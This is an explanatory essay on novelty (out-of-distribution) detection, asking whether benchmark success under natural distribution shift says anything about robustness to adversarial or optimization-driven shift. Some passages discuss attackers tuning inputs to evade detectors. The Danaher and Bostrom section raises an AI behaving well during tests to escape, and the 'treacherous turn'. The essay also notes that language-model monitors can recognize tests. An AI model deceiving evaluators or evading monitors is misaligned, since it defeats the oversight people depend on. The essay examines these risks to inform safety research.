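# Benign and adversarial distribution shift as evidence of safety progress in novelty detection

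## What novelty detection is and where unfamiliar inputs come from

Novelty detection, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, is the task of recognizing inputs that a machine learning system's training data did not prepare it for. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it will label a fox or a car as one of them, sometimes with high confidence. A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain, declining to answer and usually leaving the decision to a person.

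Detectors are useful because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a system's training data and those it meets in use. Natural, or benign, shift happens for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as hospitals buying new scanners or snow covering the road. Most published tests of detectors use natural shift. In adversarial shift, which worries many people who work on AI safety, an opponent or a search process picks inputs because the system handles them badly. It is far from obvious how much we can infer about adversarial shift from success on natural shift. This difficulty was already visible in 2016, when two research agendas listed novelty detection among the problems of AI safety.

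### Two agendas from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the problem "robustness to distributional change" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their examples was a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, its harsh cleaning materials could do a lot of harm, and if it met a pet, which its training never covered, it might try to wash the animal with soap. Unwarranted confidence is more dangerous than poor performance in a new setting, which is unsurprising. Some of the group had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and found that they made serious errors on noisy speech while reporting high confidence. A medical classifier that fails in the same way gives a wrong diagnosis without flagging it for a human to inspect.

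Amodei and colleagues formalized the problem as a model that learns from one distribution of inputs, p₀, and then runs on another, p\*. Developers have plenty of labeled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*. They want a model that often performs well on p\* and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. Amodei and colleagues conceded that there may be no time to request input, and that when the output is complicated it may be unclear what to ask.

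This setup doesn't specify where p\* comes from. Either weather or an adversary could produce it. The same document mentions the damage a malicious adversary can do elsewhere, under "security", which it lists with privacy and fairness among related problems.

About a month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues posed the problem of "inductive ambiguity identification": how to train a system to notice when its training data leave the classification of a new case highly underdetermined, and to ask about it. They took the name from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), in which Soares and Fallenstein imagined teaching a system human values from examples. If the examples label happy humans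 as good and suffering humans as bad, the simplest generalization may be that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and the system might start building animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to find the dimensions on which its examples gave no information and ask its operators about them.

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a parable about tanks. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American tanks, and it does so well on little data that the researchers grow suspicious. All the pictures of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in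 the microscope slides. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask the user for clarification.

The parable also shows that ambiguity and novelty are not quite the same. An American tank in bright sunshine may not look very strange to the network, which has seen plenty of American tanks and plenty of bright pictures. But tank type and brightness fit the training data equally well, and they give different labels for this picture. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk for a general audience, gives the example of a training set of house cats and dogs, which doesn't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. In one formal approach, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and asks whenever those hypotheses give different answers.

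The standard of success that Taylor and colleagues at MIRI had in mind was a guarantee of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They therefore set aside conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers and can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. That rate is too low for a system in which a single error could be a disaster.

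Taylor and colleagues thought the two groups had the same problem in mind, and wrote that "the underlying technical challenge is the same." MIRI's announcement of the agenda, *New paper* (2016), was a little more guarded. Its chart of correspondences between agendas uses an equals sign for two names of one concept and a tilde for similarities that are "sometimes very rough". The chart puts a tilde between ambiguity identification and robustness to distributional change.

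### Edge cases and disguised tanks

A second topic in the MIRI agenda, conservative concepts, concerns a system that makes objects as well as classifying them. Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then have it make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may well include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make but useless. The narrowest possible rule includes only the original 10,000, and since the system cannot copy any of them perfectly, it can make nothing. A conservative concept falls between these rules and includes ordinary new screwdrivers but excludes atypical ones, even when they formally qualify.

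MIRI contrasted conservative concepts with ambiguity identification using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and a cat within reach. A robot that identifies ambiguities notices that the answer to "Are cats food?" is unclear and asks its operator. A robot with a conservative concept of food assumes that cats are not included, because a cook does less harm by recognizing too few foods than too many. Taylor and colleagues suggested combining the two ideas by defining the conservative concept as everything that is unambiguously a positive case, though they were unsure whether "conservative" describes a natural category of concepts.

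In the screwdriver example, a classifier that only sorts the objects people bring to it needs negative training examples that resemble the negatives it will meet. If a system instead searches for the object with the highest classifier score, the negatives that matter are edge cases, which Taylor and colleagues observed are often poorly represented in the training set. Adding edge cases helps only to a degree, because people find weird objects hard to label and neural networks trained on many such examples still fail on others. MIRI expected the problem to grow as systems search wider ranges of solutions than people can consider.

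The agenda also gives a reason to doubt natural shift as evidence. Taylor and colleagues asked what happens when the data a system encounters depend on the system's own behavior. For example, the Soviets might learn that the Americans have deployed a tank classifier and start disguising their tanks, imperfectly, as American ones. The test data would then no longer resemble the training data, and in their words "the guarantees disappear". Spammers were already rewriting their messages in response to spam filters. For remedies, Taylor and colleagues pointed to research on adversarial machine learning, but they expected that adapting it to their setting would take a fair bit of effort.

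The agenda equates its problem with distributional change and, a page later, describes a form of distributional change that the available methods cannot handle. By contrast, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, has separate entries for distributional shift and robustness to adversaries.

### How researchers score a detector

Neither agenda included a way to measure progress. Researchers today usually follow the procedure in OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers. In the procedure that *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, which supplies the familiar images. They take unfamiliar images from other public datasets whose categories do not overlap with the first dataset's. The detector then scores every test image and labels it unfamiliar if the score reaches a set threshold.

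Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes this area as the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

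Five images are enough to work one out. Suppose a detector sits on top of the cat-and-dog classifier and produces these scores:

| Image | Status | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | familiar | 0.1 |
| Spaniel | familiar | 0.2 |
| Blurred cat | familiar | 0.6 |
| Fox | unfamiliar | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digit | unfamiliar | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the two unfamiliar images with each of the three familiar ones gives six pairs. The digit scores above all three familiar images. The fox scores above the tabby and the spaniel but below the blurred cat. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 83%. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Because the fox scores below the blurred cat, no threshold classifies all five images correctly. A threshold of 0.4 catches both unfamiliar images but raises a false alarm on the blurred cat, while a threshold of 0.7 avoids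 the false alarm but misses the fox.

The fox is an example of near novelty, and the digit is an example of far novelty. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as airplanes and birds, OpenOOD's near group consists of photographs of other kinds of object, and its far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The larger ImageNet-1K dataset has 1,000 categories, which makes it hard to separate near from far cleanly by subject, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how hard detectors found them. In a stricter version of the test, corrupted or restyled images of known categories, like the blurred cat, count as familiar. Every method that Zhang and colleagues tried had serious difficulty with this version.

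Scores have improved faster on far inputs than on near ones. On ImageNet-1K, a simple baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer reached an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. ASH, a later method that reshapes the classifier's internal activations, reached 78.17% and 95.74%, a gain of about two points on the harder near group and more than ten on the easier far group. Across methods, Zhang and colleagues found that near and far scores tend to improve together, but near scores improve more slowly. Both groups are natural shifts, and even here progress on one kind of unfamiliar input only partly carries over to another.

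Scores have risen since, but AUROC can overstate how dependable a detector is. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.74% for a recent method on Textures, a far dataset, and 84.16% on NINCO, a near one. On NINCO, when the threshold holds one of the two kinds of error to 5%, the other reaches 60.90%, which is far from MIRI's standard of zero significant mistakes.

Tuning adds a further complication because many detectors have settings that researchers fit on samples of unfamiliar data. Researchers usually test the fitted detector on different images from the same unfamiliar dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) instead withheld the entire dataset during fitting. A linear rule fitted to the classifier's features scored 98.91% on ImageNet under the usual test and 91.65% when the unfamiliar dataset was withheld. With CIFAR-100, a set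 of small photographs in 100 categories, the result fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the 80.84% achieved by a method that needed no fitting. Most of the apparent gain from fitting came from recognizing the particular dataset. Lee and Kang found no such inflation from the most common practice, which is to choose a single constant on a separate validation dataset.

A detector with a high AUROC may also miss inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images, then by how well they find cases where gaps in what the model has learned cause avoidable error. The two rankings were largely different.

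They also give the best possible score for an input x, which is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs and p_id that of familiar ones. The ratio measures how much more common x is among the unfamiliar inputs than among the familiar. This matters for the dispute about natural and adversarial shift because the ratio depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from, so a detector that is ideal for one source need not be ideal for another. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends that unfamiliar test data be a good representation of what the model could see in the real world, which is sound advice if someone can say in advance what the model will see.

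### Four causes of shift

Researchers often classify shifts by their statistics. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses three main headings: selection bias, where the training data misrepresent the population; spurious correlation, such as the sunshine in the tank pictures; and label shift, where the mix of correct answers changes. These categories help researchers choose a statistical remedy, but they don't record what caused the shift. The cause matters at least as much as the statistical type for judging whether a test result will carry over.

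Natural shift arises independently of the system. For example, snow can cover the lane markings that a driving system learned to recognize in summer.

Self-induced shift comes from the system's own actions or outputs. For example, if a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet side street, the street fills up and the app faces traffic that its records do not cover, though nobody intended to cause an error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, includes the general point that a system's policy can change the situations it encounters even when the rules of its environment stay fixed.

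An optimizer produces distribution shift by selecting the highest-scoring of many options, which favors options whose scores are mistakenly high. For example, a shopper who sorts ten thousand listings by price and takes the cheapest will often land on a misprint, even though misprints are rare and no one planted this one. This selection pressure produces the tiny screwdriver, and it also underlies Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops tracking its target once something optimizes the measure.

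Adversarial shift covers inputs that an opponent designs to cause errors and inputs that a search process finds because the system misjudges them. A spammer, for example, rewords a message until the filter lets it through. An attacker can similarly adjust an input until a novelty detector scores it as less unfamiliar.

These categories overlap. The disguised tanks are an opponent's work, but they are also self-induced, because the Soviets would not have disguised them if the Americans had not deployed a classifier. A robot that searches for the highest-scoring plan and then carries it out combines selection with self-induced shift. A smuggler who waits for fog before driving past a border camera is an opponent who has chosen an input that nature made. The photograph may look like any other taken in fog, but the smuggler drives past only when it is foggy.

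## Why the source of a shift changes what a test result shows

A novelty detector might miss 1% of the unfamiliar inputs that would lead to a bad outcome. That rate is acceptable for many purposes if the inputs arrive naturally, one at a time. But the same detector could be attached to a planner, a program that generates possible plans, drops the ones the detector flags and carries out the highest-scoring plan that remains. If the planner generates 100 bad plans, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 bad plans, it is about 99%.

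A detector that misses 1% of bad inputs has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100, whether the inputs arise naturally or come from a planner searching for a plan. In natural use, each catch prevents a separate accident because a person takes over. When the detector flags a plan, the planner moves on to the next, and only the plan it carries out has consequences. Natural use therefore produces one failure per hundred dangerous occasions, while the planner can fail on 63 of every hundred occasions when it chooses a plan. Reducing the planner's failure rate to 1% would require a detector miss rate of about 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement.

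### When misses are correlated

The calculation assumes that a bad plan the detector misses outscores the good plans. Otherwise the planner carries out a good plan and the miss does no harm. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, so that catching one bad plan doesn't change the chance of catching the next. Real detectors rarely meet this second assumption, because they tend to miss similar things together.

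The table compares independent misses with two other cases in which the average miss rate is still 1%. In one, the bad options come in groups of ten near-copies, and the detector catches or misses each group as a whole. In the other, nine out of ten detectors of a given design miss nothing, one in ten misses 10% of bad inputs, and nobody knows which kind the planner has.

| Bad options tried | Independent misses | Groups of ten near-copies | One detector in ten is weak |
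|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 10% |

This kind of correlation helps the defender, sometimes a lot. In the last column, searching beyond 100 options gains almost nothing, because nine times out of ten there is no miss to find. But 63% isn't an upper limit. An attacker can deliberately try dissimilar options, and can use the detector's scores to choose what to try next, so that the draws are no longer random. Once the attacker finds a miss, near-copies of that option provide more.

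A deeper problem is that the arithmetic holds the miss rate at 1% throughout. If researchers measured that rate on natural inputs, the detector may miss far more of the planner's options, because those options may be of a different kind.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave simple models of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In these models, a decision-maker wants to maximize a goal G but can observe only M, a measurable proxy for G, and so accepts only states of the world where M exceeds some cutoff.

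Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals the goal G plus random error, an option with a very high M probably has a high G, but also a large error in its favor. If G and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero, an option with an M of 4 has a G of 2 on average. Choosing the option with the highest M is still sensible, and someone who knows the size of the noise can correct the estimate. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat.

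Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A learner may fit a simple curve to data from a narrow range where the more complicated terms are too small to notice, but those terms dominate further out. Or the relationship may change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relationship between its readings and storm damage changes at the speeds that matter most. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

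Causal Goodhart occurs only when the decision-maker intervenes in the world as well as choosing among its states. For example, someone might use a perfectly accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding in the original model, because the action breaks the relationship the model described.

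Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In one model, this agent learns which proxy the decision-maker uses, then favors states where the value of its own goal and the proxy's error are both large. When the decision-maker later selects for a high proxy score, that selection also serves the other agent. A well-known example is the story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, after which people bred cobras to collect it.

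Extremal and causal Goodhart produce unfamiliar inputs without an opponent. A search for the highest score leaves the range of the training data because the highest scores lie outside it, and an action that changes the world can leave it in a state that no past record covers. Regressional Goodhart need not produce anything unfamiliar. If a planner picks the plan that a detector rates least unfamiliar out of a hundred, it will tend to pick one whose unfamiliarity the detector has underestimated, but that plan may still be ordinary.

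*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. The complaint is fair, since the adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's account does its damage through the other three mechanisms. This overlap gives some hope that robustness to benign shift will transfer to adversarial shift. A detector that holds up when a search with no hostile intent drives it to extremes can resist one of the methods an opponent would use, though only one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of increasing optimization of a proxy, but they cautioned that their results may not hold for the adversarial form, because their models weren't capable enough to attempt it.

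The damage from selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed the same basic model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. They found only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common, and the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there is a sign of a worse option. A test on ordinary inputs mostly samples ordinary errors, so it may not reveal that two detectors with the same average error differ greatly in how often they make enormous ones.

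### Extreme solutions and wider options

*Edge instantiation* (2016), by MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines edge instantiation as the tendency of the highest-scoring solution in a search to lie at an extreme edge of the set of possible solutions, where people find it bizarre. Its main example is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal doesn't specify a size, so the system would get the most faces by making each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed more generally that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

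Edge instantiation is a further problem beyond the ambiguity in MIRI's tank parable. A system that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might occasionally surprise its designers, but a maximizer surprises them systematically. Yudkowsky also expected simple patches to fail. In one example, an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It then uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workplace.

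A novelty detector attached to a planner is a patch of this kind. It removes the extreme solutions that it recognizes, and the planner moves to the best of what remains. Extreme solutions are unusual almost by definition, so a screwdriver two millimeters long should be easy to detect, but whether it is depends on what the detector measures. A detector that works from photographs without a scale can't tell a tiny screwdriver from a normal one, and a search that drives every unconstrained feature to an extreme will produce extremes in features that the detector doesn't measure.

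*Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes cases where a system behaves well during development and badly later, when it has become more capable or has more options. The article compares testing to drawing from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. If the two barrels are similar, draws from one can still be informative about the other.

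The article gives a rough formula for what it calls "more options, more problems". Let U be the quantity the system maximizes and V what people value, with V set to zero for not running the system. During development the system chooses from a narrow set of policies, Π₁, and the policy with the highest U also has a positive V. Later U stays the same, but the system chooses from a wider set, Π₂, in which the policy with the highest U has a negative V. For instance, a cleaning robot might score points for each item it clears from the floor in an hour. In a laboratory with only shelves, its best plan is to shelve everything, but in a house with an open window it can clear more by throwing things out.

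The robot can fail this way without any strategy. Arbital distinguishes this failure from a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a system knows its goals differ from its programmers' and behaves well until the programmers can no longer correct it. Another category, "revving into the red", covers systems in which intense computation makes some component behave strangely.

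A benchmark of natural images corresponds to the first barrel, and the plans a detector receives from an optimizer correspond to the second. A good benchmark result therefore gives no statistical guarantee about those plans. It may still be evidence about them, and how strong that evidence is depends on the probabilities involved.

### What a pass is worth

We can quantify this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before any test, a detector has a 20% chance of holding up under selection. Suppose also that it has a 95% chance of passing a natural benchmark if it would hold up, and an 80% chance if it wouldn't. These numbers are illustrative, but they describe a plausible situation in which most respectable detectors pass.

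Out of 1,000 such detectors, 200 would hold up, and 190 of those pass. The other 800 would not, and 640 of those pass. Of the 830 that pass, 190 would hold up, so a pass raises the probability from 20% to about 23%. Only 10 of the 170 that fail would hold up, so a failure lowers the probability to about 6%.

The asymmetry comes from the ratio of the two chances. A pass is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, times as likely from a detector that would hold up as from one that wouldn't, which is weak evidence that the detector would hold up. A failure is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter, as likely, which is much stronger evidence that it wouldn't. Natural benchmarks with these numbers are good for eliminating candidates but provide little support for certifying them.

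Passing many benchmarks adds less evidence when the results are correlated. If each result were independent given the detector's true quality, ten passes would raise the probability from 20% to about 58%. But if a fragile detector passes one natural benchmark because nobody chose the images to defeat it, it will probably pass the next nine for the same reason. If the ten results always agree, ten passes raise the probability only to 23%, the same as one pass.

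The asymmetry would disappear if fragile detectors usually failed. If only 20% of them passed a harder benchmark, while 95% of robust ones still did, a single pass would raise the probability that a detector is robust to 54%. This is a reason to test on near novelty rather than far novelty. If developers instead tune every detector until it passes, a pass is equally likely whether or not the detector is robust, so it provides no evidence. Lee and Kang found a mild version of this problem, in which scores were inflated when researchers fit and tested detectors on the same unfamiliar dataset.

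The asymmetry could reverse if robustness reduced natural performance. If a robust detector passes 60% of the time and a fragile one 80%, a pass lowers the probability that the detector is robust from 20% to about 16%, and a failure raises it to 33%. This is plausible. Hendrycks and a coauthor noted in a post on open problems for the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, dramatically reduced the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers at the time. Which of these cases describes novelty detectors is an empirical question that depends on how natural and adversarial scores correlate across real models.

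### Danaher's objection and the con man

A dispute about testing whole AI systems raised the same issue. The legal scholar John Danaher described a natural reply to predictions of AI catastrophe, that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proves safe. Arbital quotes this reply as the "safety test objection". *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) examined Bostrom's answer, that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well in the test in order to get out.

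Danaher compared this answer to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists respond to the problem of evil by arguing that seemingly pointless suffering may serve some good beyond human understanding. In both cases, people appeal to a mind much greater than ours to reject an inference from how things seem to how they are. Danaher thought this reasoning had a serious drawback, because if an AI can hide its abilities, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson might already be hiding theirs. Danaher likened the position to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't establish that the sun will rise tomorrow, but applied only to AI.

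Danaher considered two opposite conclusions from this and did not fully settle on either. One is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurdity, so people should abandon or revise it and keep trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right, the danger is even worse than he suggests, and all AI research should stop.

In his reply, which appears in the Arbital article, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who is supposed to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because both an altruist and a con man would hand them over. The likelihood ratio is about 1:1, so the evidence leaves the probability where it was. This is a specific reason for doubt, whereas Hume's argument applies to all induction, and it leaves other kinds of evidence open. Yudkowsky suggested recording an AI's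 thought processes from the start, so that the record would include its first intention to hide them. He seems right to measure the strength of evidence by likelihood ratios, and his reply answers the charge of general scepticism well.

However, it applies only to systems that can act strategically, and most novelty detectors can't. A detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images has no goals and no awareness of being tested, so it can't behave well during a test in order to misbehave later.

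Test results can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 without any deception, because the test may not measure the property that matters. A cheap padlock and an expensive one will both keep a gate shut in the wind, so a year of windy weather provides little evidence about which one a thief could open. The Bayes example also involved no deception, and its ratio for a pass was 1.2.

The cause matters in practice because the padlock problem has a remedy. The owner can hire a locksmith to try to pick the lock, which will respond exactly as it would to a thief. Likewise, if a detector's parts have no goals, researchers can attack it as often as they like, with full knowledge of how it works. Danaher's confidence in careful testing is largely justified for such detectors, provided the tests include the kind of selection the detectors will face.

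A detector is harder to test when it monitors a strategic agent. The detector has no goals, but the agent that supplies its inputs does, and if that agent behaves normally during the trial, there is no abnormal behavior to detect. Yudkowsky's reply then applies to the detector and the agent together. It may also apply to the detector itself if developers build it from a capable language model, since some of those models can recognize tests.

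### The case for natural benchmarks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes a good case for working on natural and extreme events alongside attacks. Part of the case is that automated systems can do harm without anyone intending it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. In a more everyday example, a driving system will meet stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or shown on LED displays, and it should ignore those on a T-shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. A detector that refers such cases to a person prevents crashes even if it would be useless against a saboteur.

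Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors for people who run dangerous systems. They drew on research into "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which avoid disasters unusually well and depend on early warnings. Operators who hear too many false alarms stop paying attention, so their detectors need a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate. Natural data are right for measuring false alarms because nearly everything an operator sees is natural.

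Natural and adversarial failures may also have a common cause. Hendrycks and colleagues identified the central difficulty in anomaly detection as finding internal representations that work for anomalies the model has never seen. One symptom they noted was that detectors for large images could not reliably flag random noise. A representation that fails on noise gives an attacker an obvious way to evade detection, and a better representation might remove it. They thought it might be possible to unify research on adversarial robustness with research on rare events, and suggested that systems built to withstand worst-case attacks may also withstand the worst events that occur by chance. They did not claim the reverse, that success under natural shift implies success against adversaries, which is the inference in question here.

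An opponent who can choose any input can choose a natural one, as the smuggler who waits for fog does. For a fixed set of inputs, the worst-case error therefore can't be lower than the average error on the natural inputs in that set. Doing well on natural inputs is a minimum requirement for robustness, so failure on a natural benchmark is strong evidence that a detector is not robust. In their later post, Hendrycks and the coauthor judged that the field was still some way short of this minimum, because even perfect classification accuracy would not come close to solving anomaly detection in simple, non-adversarial settings.

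Natural benchmarks are also easier to work with. Two laboratories that run the same detector on the same images get the same score, and they can tell within a day whether a change helped. The result of an attack depends on the attacker's skill, so a detector may do well only because the attack was weak. Hendrycks and colleagues still wanted benchmarks to be difficult. They recommended "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy rather than mild shifts. They also recommended environments in which a system's outputs change its later inputs.

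Hendrycks and colleagues stated explicitly that none of this is enough for a proxy under optimization. If one neural network scores outcomes and another is optimized to maximize the score, the second is rewarded for finding and exploiting the first one's errors, much as an attacker would. They concluded that learned proxies must become adversarially robust. They saw anomaly detectors as a second layer that could help catch when a proxy is being gamed, but the detector would then come under the same optimization pressure.

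### When the worst case is the right standard

Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people conflate several different reasons for making worst-case assumptions. One reason is that something is optimizing against you. In that case, it isn't reassuring that few of the possible actions would be disastrous, because a powerful process is searching for exactly those actions. Blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little.

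A bad outcome can also occur because most of the available options happen to be bad. Shlegeris's example is neural network training, which may well produce a model with bad goals if most of the models it could find have bad goals. But the training process isn't optimizing for harm, so if half the models it could find were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk in such cases depends on how common failures are, whereas under optimization against you it depends on whether any exist.

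The number of options available for selection determines whether the frequency of a detector's misses matters or only their existence. A detector with a 1% miss rate fails 1% of the time on a single natural input, so only the frequency matters. With ten independent options, it fails up to 9.6% of the time. With 500, it can fail nearly every time, so it matters only whether misses exist. Many real systems fall somewhere in between. A planner that compares ten options puts much less pressure on its detector than an attacker with a month and a cluster of computers, so the two cases need different standards.

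Shlegeris also gave a reason for worst-case assumptions that doesn't depend on any prediction. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions, but not vice versa. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that worst cases are often far easier to reason about than realistic ones. A realistic test of a novelty detector requires some estimate of what it will encounter in use, while a worst-case standard doesn't.

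A drawback of a worst-case standard is that it can be trivial or impossible to meet. A detector that flags every input never misses anything, so a limit on misses means little without a limit on false alarms. But there may be no detector that meets both limits, and a hospital that insisted on one would forgo a detector that catches 99% of the scans its classifier can't handle.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm a single error can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, isolated an easier part of the alignment problem by assuming that no individual decision matters much. Under this assumption, developers can train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When the inputs change, the system may perform poorly for a while, but it will adapt as they retrain it on new data. Good average performance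 is therefore enough, and distributional shift is no longer a special concern.

Christiano's condition can hold under adversarial shift and fail under natural shift. Spam filters face opponents every day, but a missed spam message wastes only a few seconds, and the filter's developers can add it to the next round of training. Good average performance is enough as long as they retrain faster than the spammers adapt. A detector used to decide whether to shut down a chemical plant faces mostly natural shift, but a single miss could kill people before anyone can retrain it.

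## What learning theory can guarantee when test inputs are arbitrary

A worst-case standard is only useful if some system can meet it. Ordinary learning theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Without that assumption, a system that must answer every time has no useful guarantee, since an opponent can send it only inputs that it gets wrong. Since 2008, learning theorists have proved several guarantees for systems that may abstain. These hold even when an opponent picks the test inputs, but all of them have drawbacks.

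### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning as a game between a learner and its environment. The learner knows a set of hypotheses H, and the environment picks the correct rule from this set. The environment then supplies any inputs it chooses, one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The probability of failure must be small, and the number of "I don't know" replies must be limited.

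The simplest KWIK learner asks whenever the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree. Suppose it has four possible rules for MIRI's tank pictures, based on the shape of the tank and the weather:

| Label the tank "Soviet" if | Soviet shape, sunny | American shape, cloudy | American shape, sunny | Soviet shape, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shape is Soviet | Soviet | American | American | Soviet |
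| it is sunny | Soviet | American | Soviet | American |
| both | Soviet | American | American | American |
| either | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet |

The training pictures cover only the first two columns, and all four rules fit them. Suppose the first new picture has a Soviet shape in sunshine. The learner answers "Soviet". The second has an American shape in sunshine, and the rules split two against two, so the learner requests a label from the user. The user replies "American", which eliminates the second and fourth rules. The third picture has a Soviet shape under cloud. The two remaining rules disagree, so the learner requests another label, and the reply "Soviet" leaves only the first rule. From then on, the learner answers every picture correctly without requesting labels.

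When labels contain no noise, this method makes at most |H| − 1 queries, because each query eliminates at least one hypothesis and never the correct one. Here the limit is three, and the run used two. The same guarantees hold under natural and adversarial shift. An adversary who chose the images could control when the learner makes a query, but could not cause an error or make the queries continue forever.

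The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the Soviets disguise a tank with an American outline and drive it out on a cloudy day. None of the four hypotheses allows for disguises, so all four classify the tank as American. The learner abstains only when its hypotheses disagree, so it answers "American" without asking.

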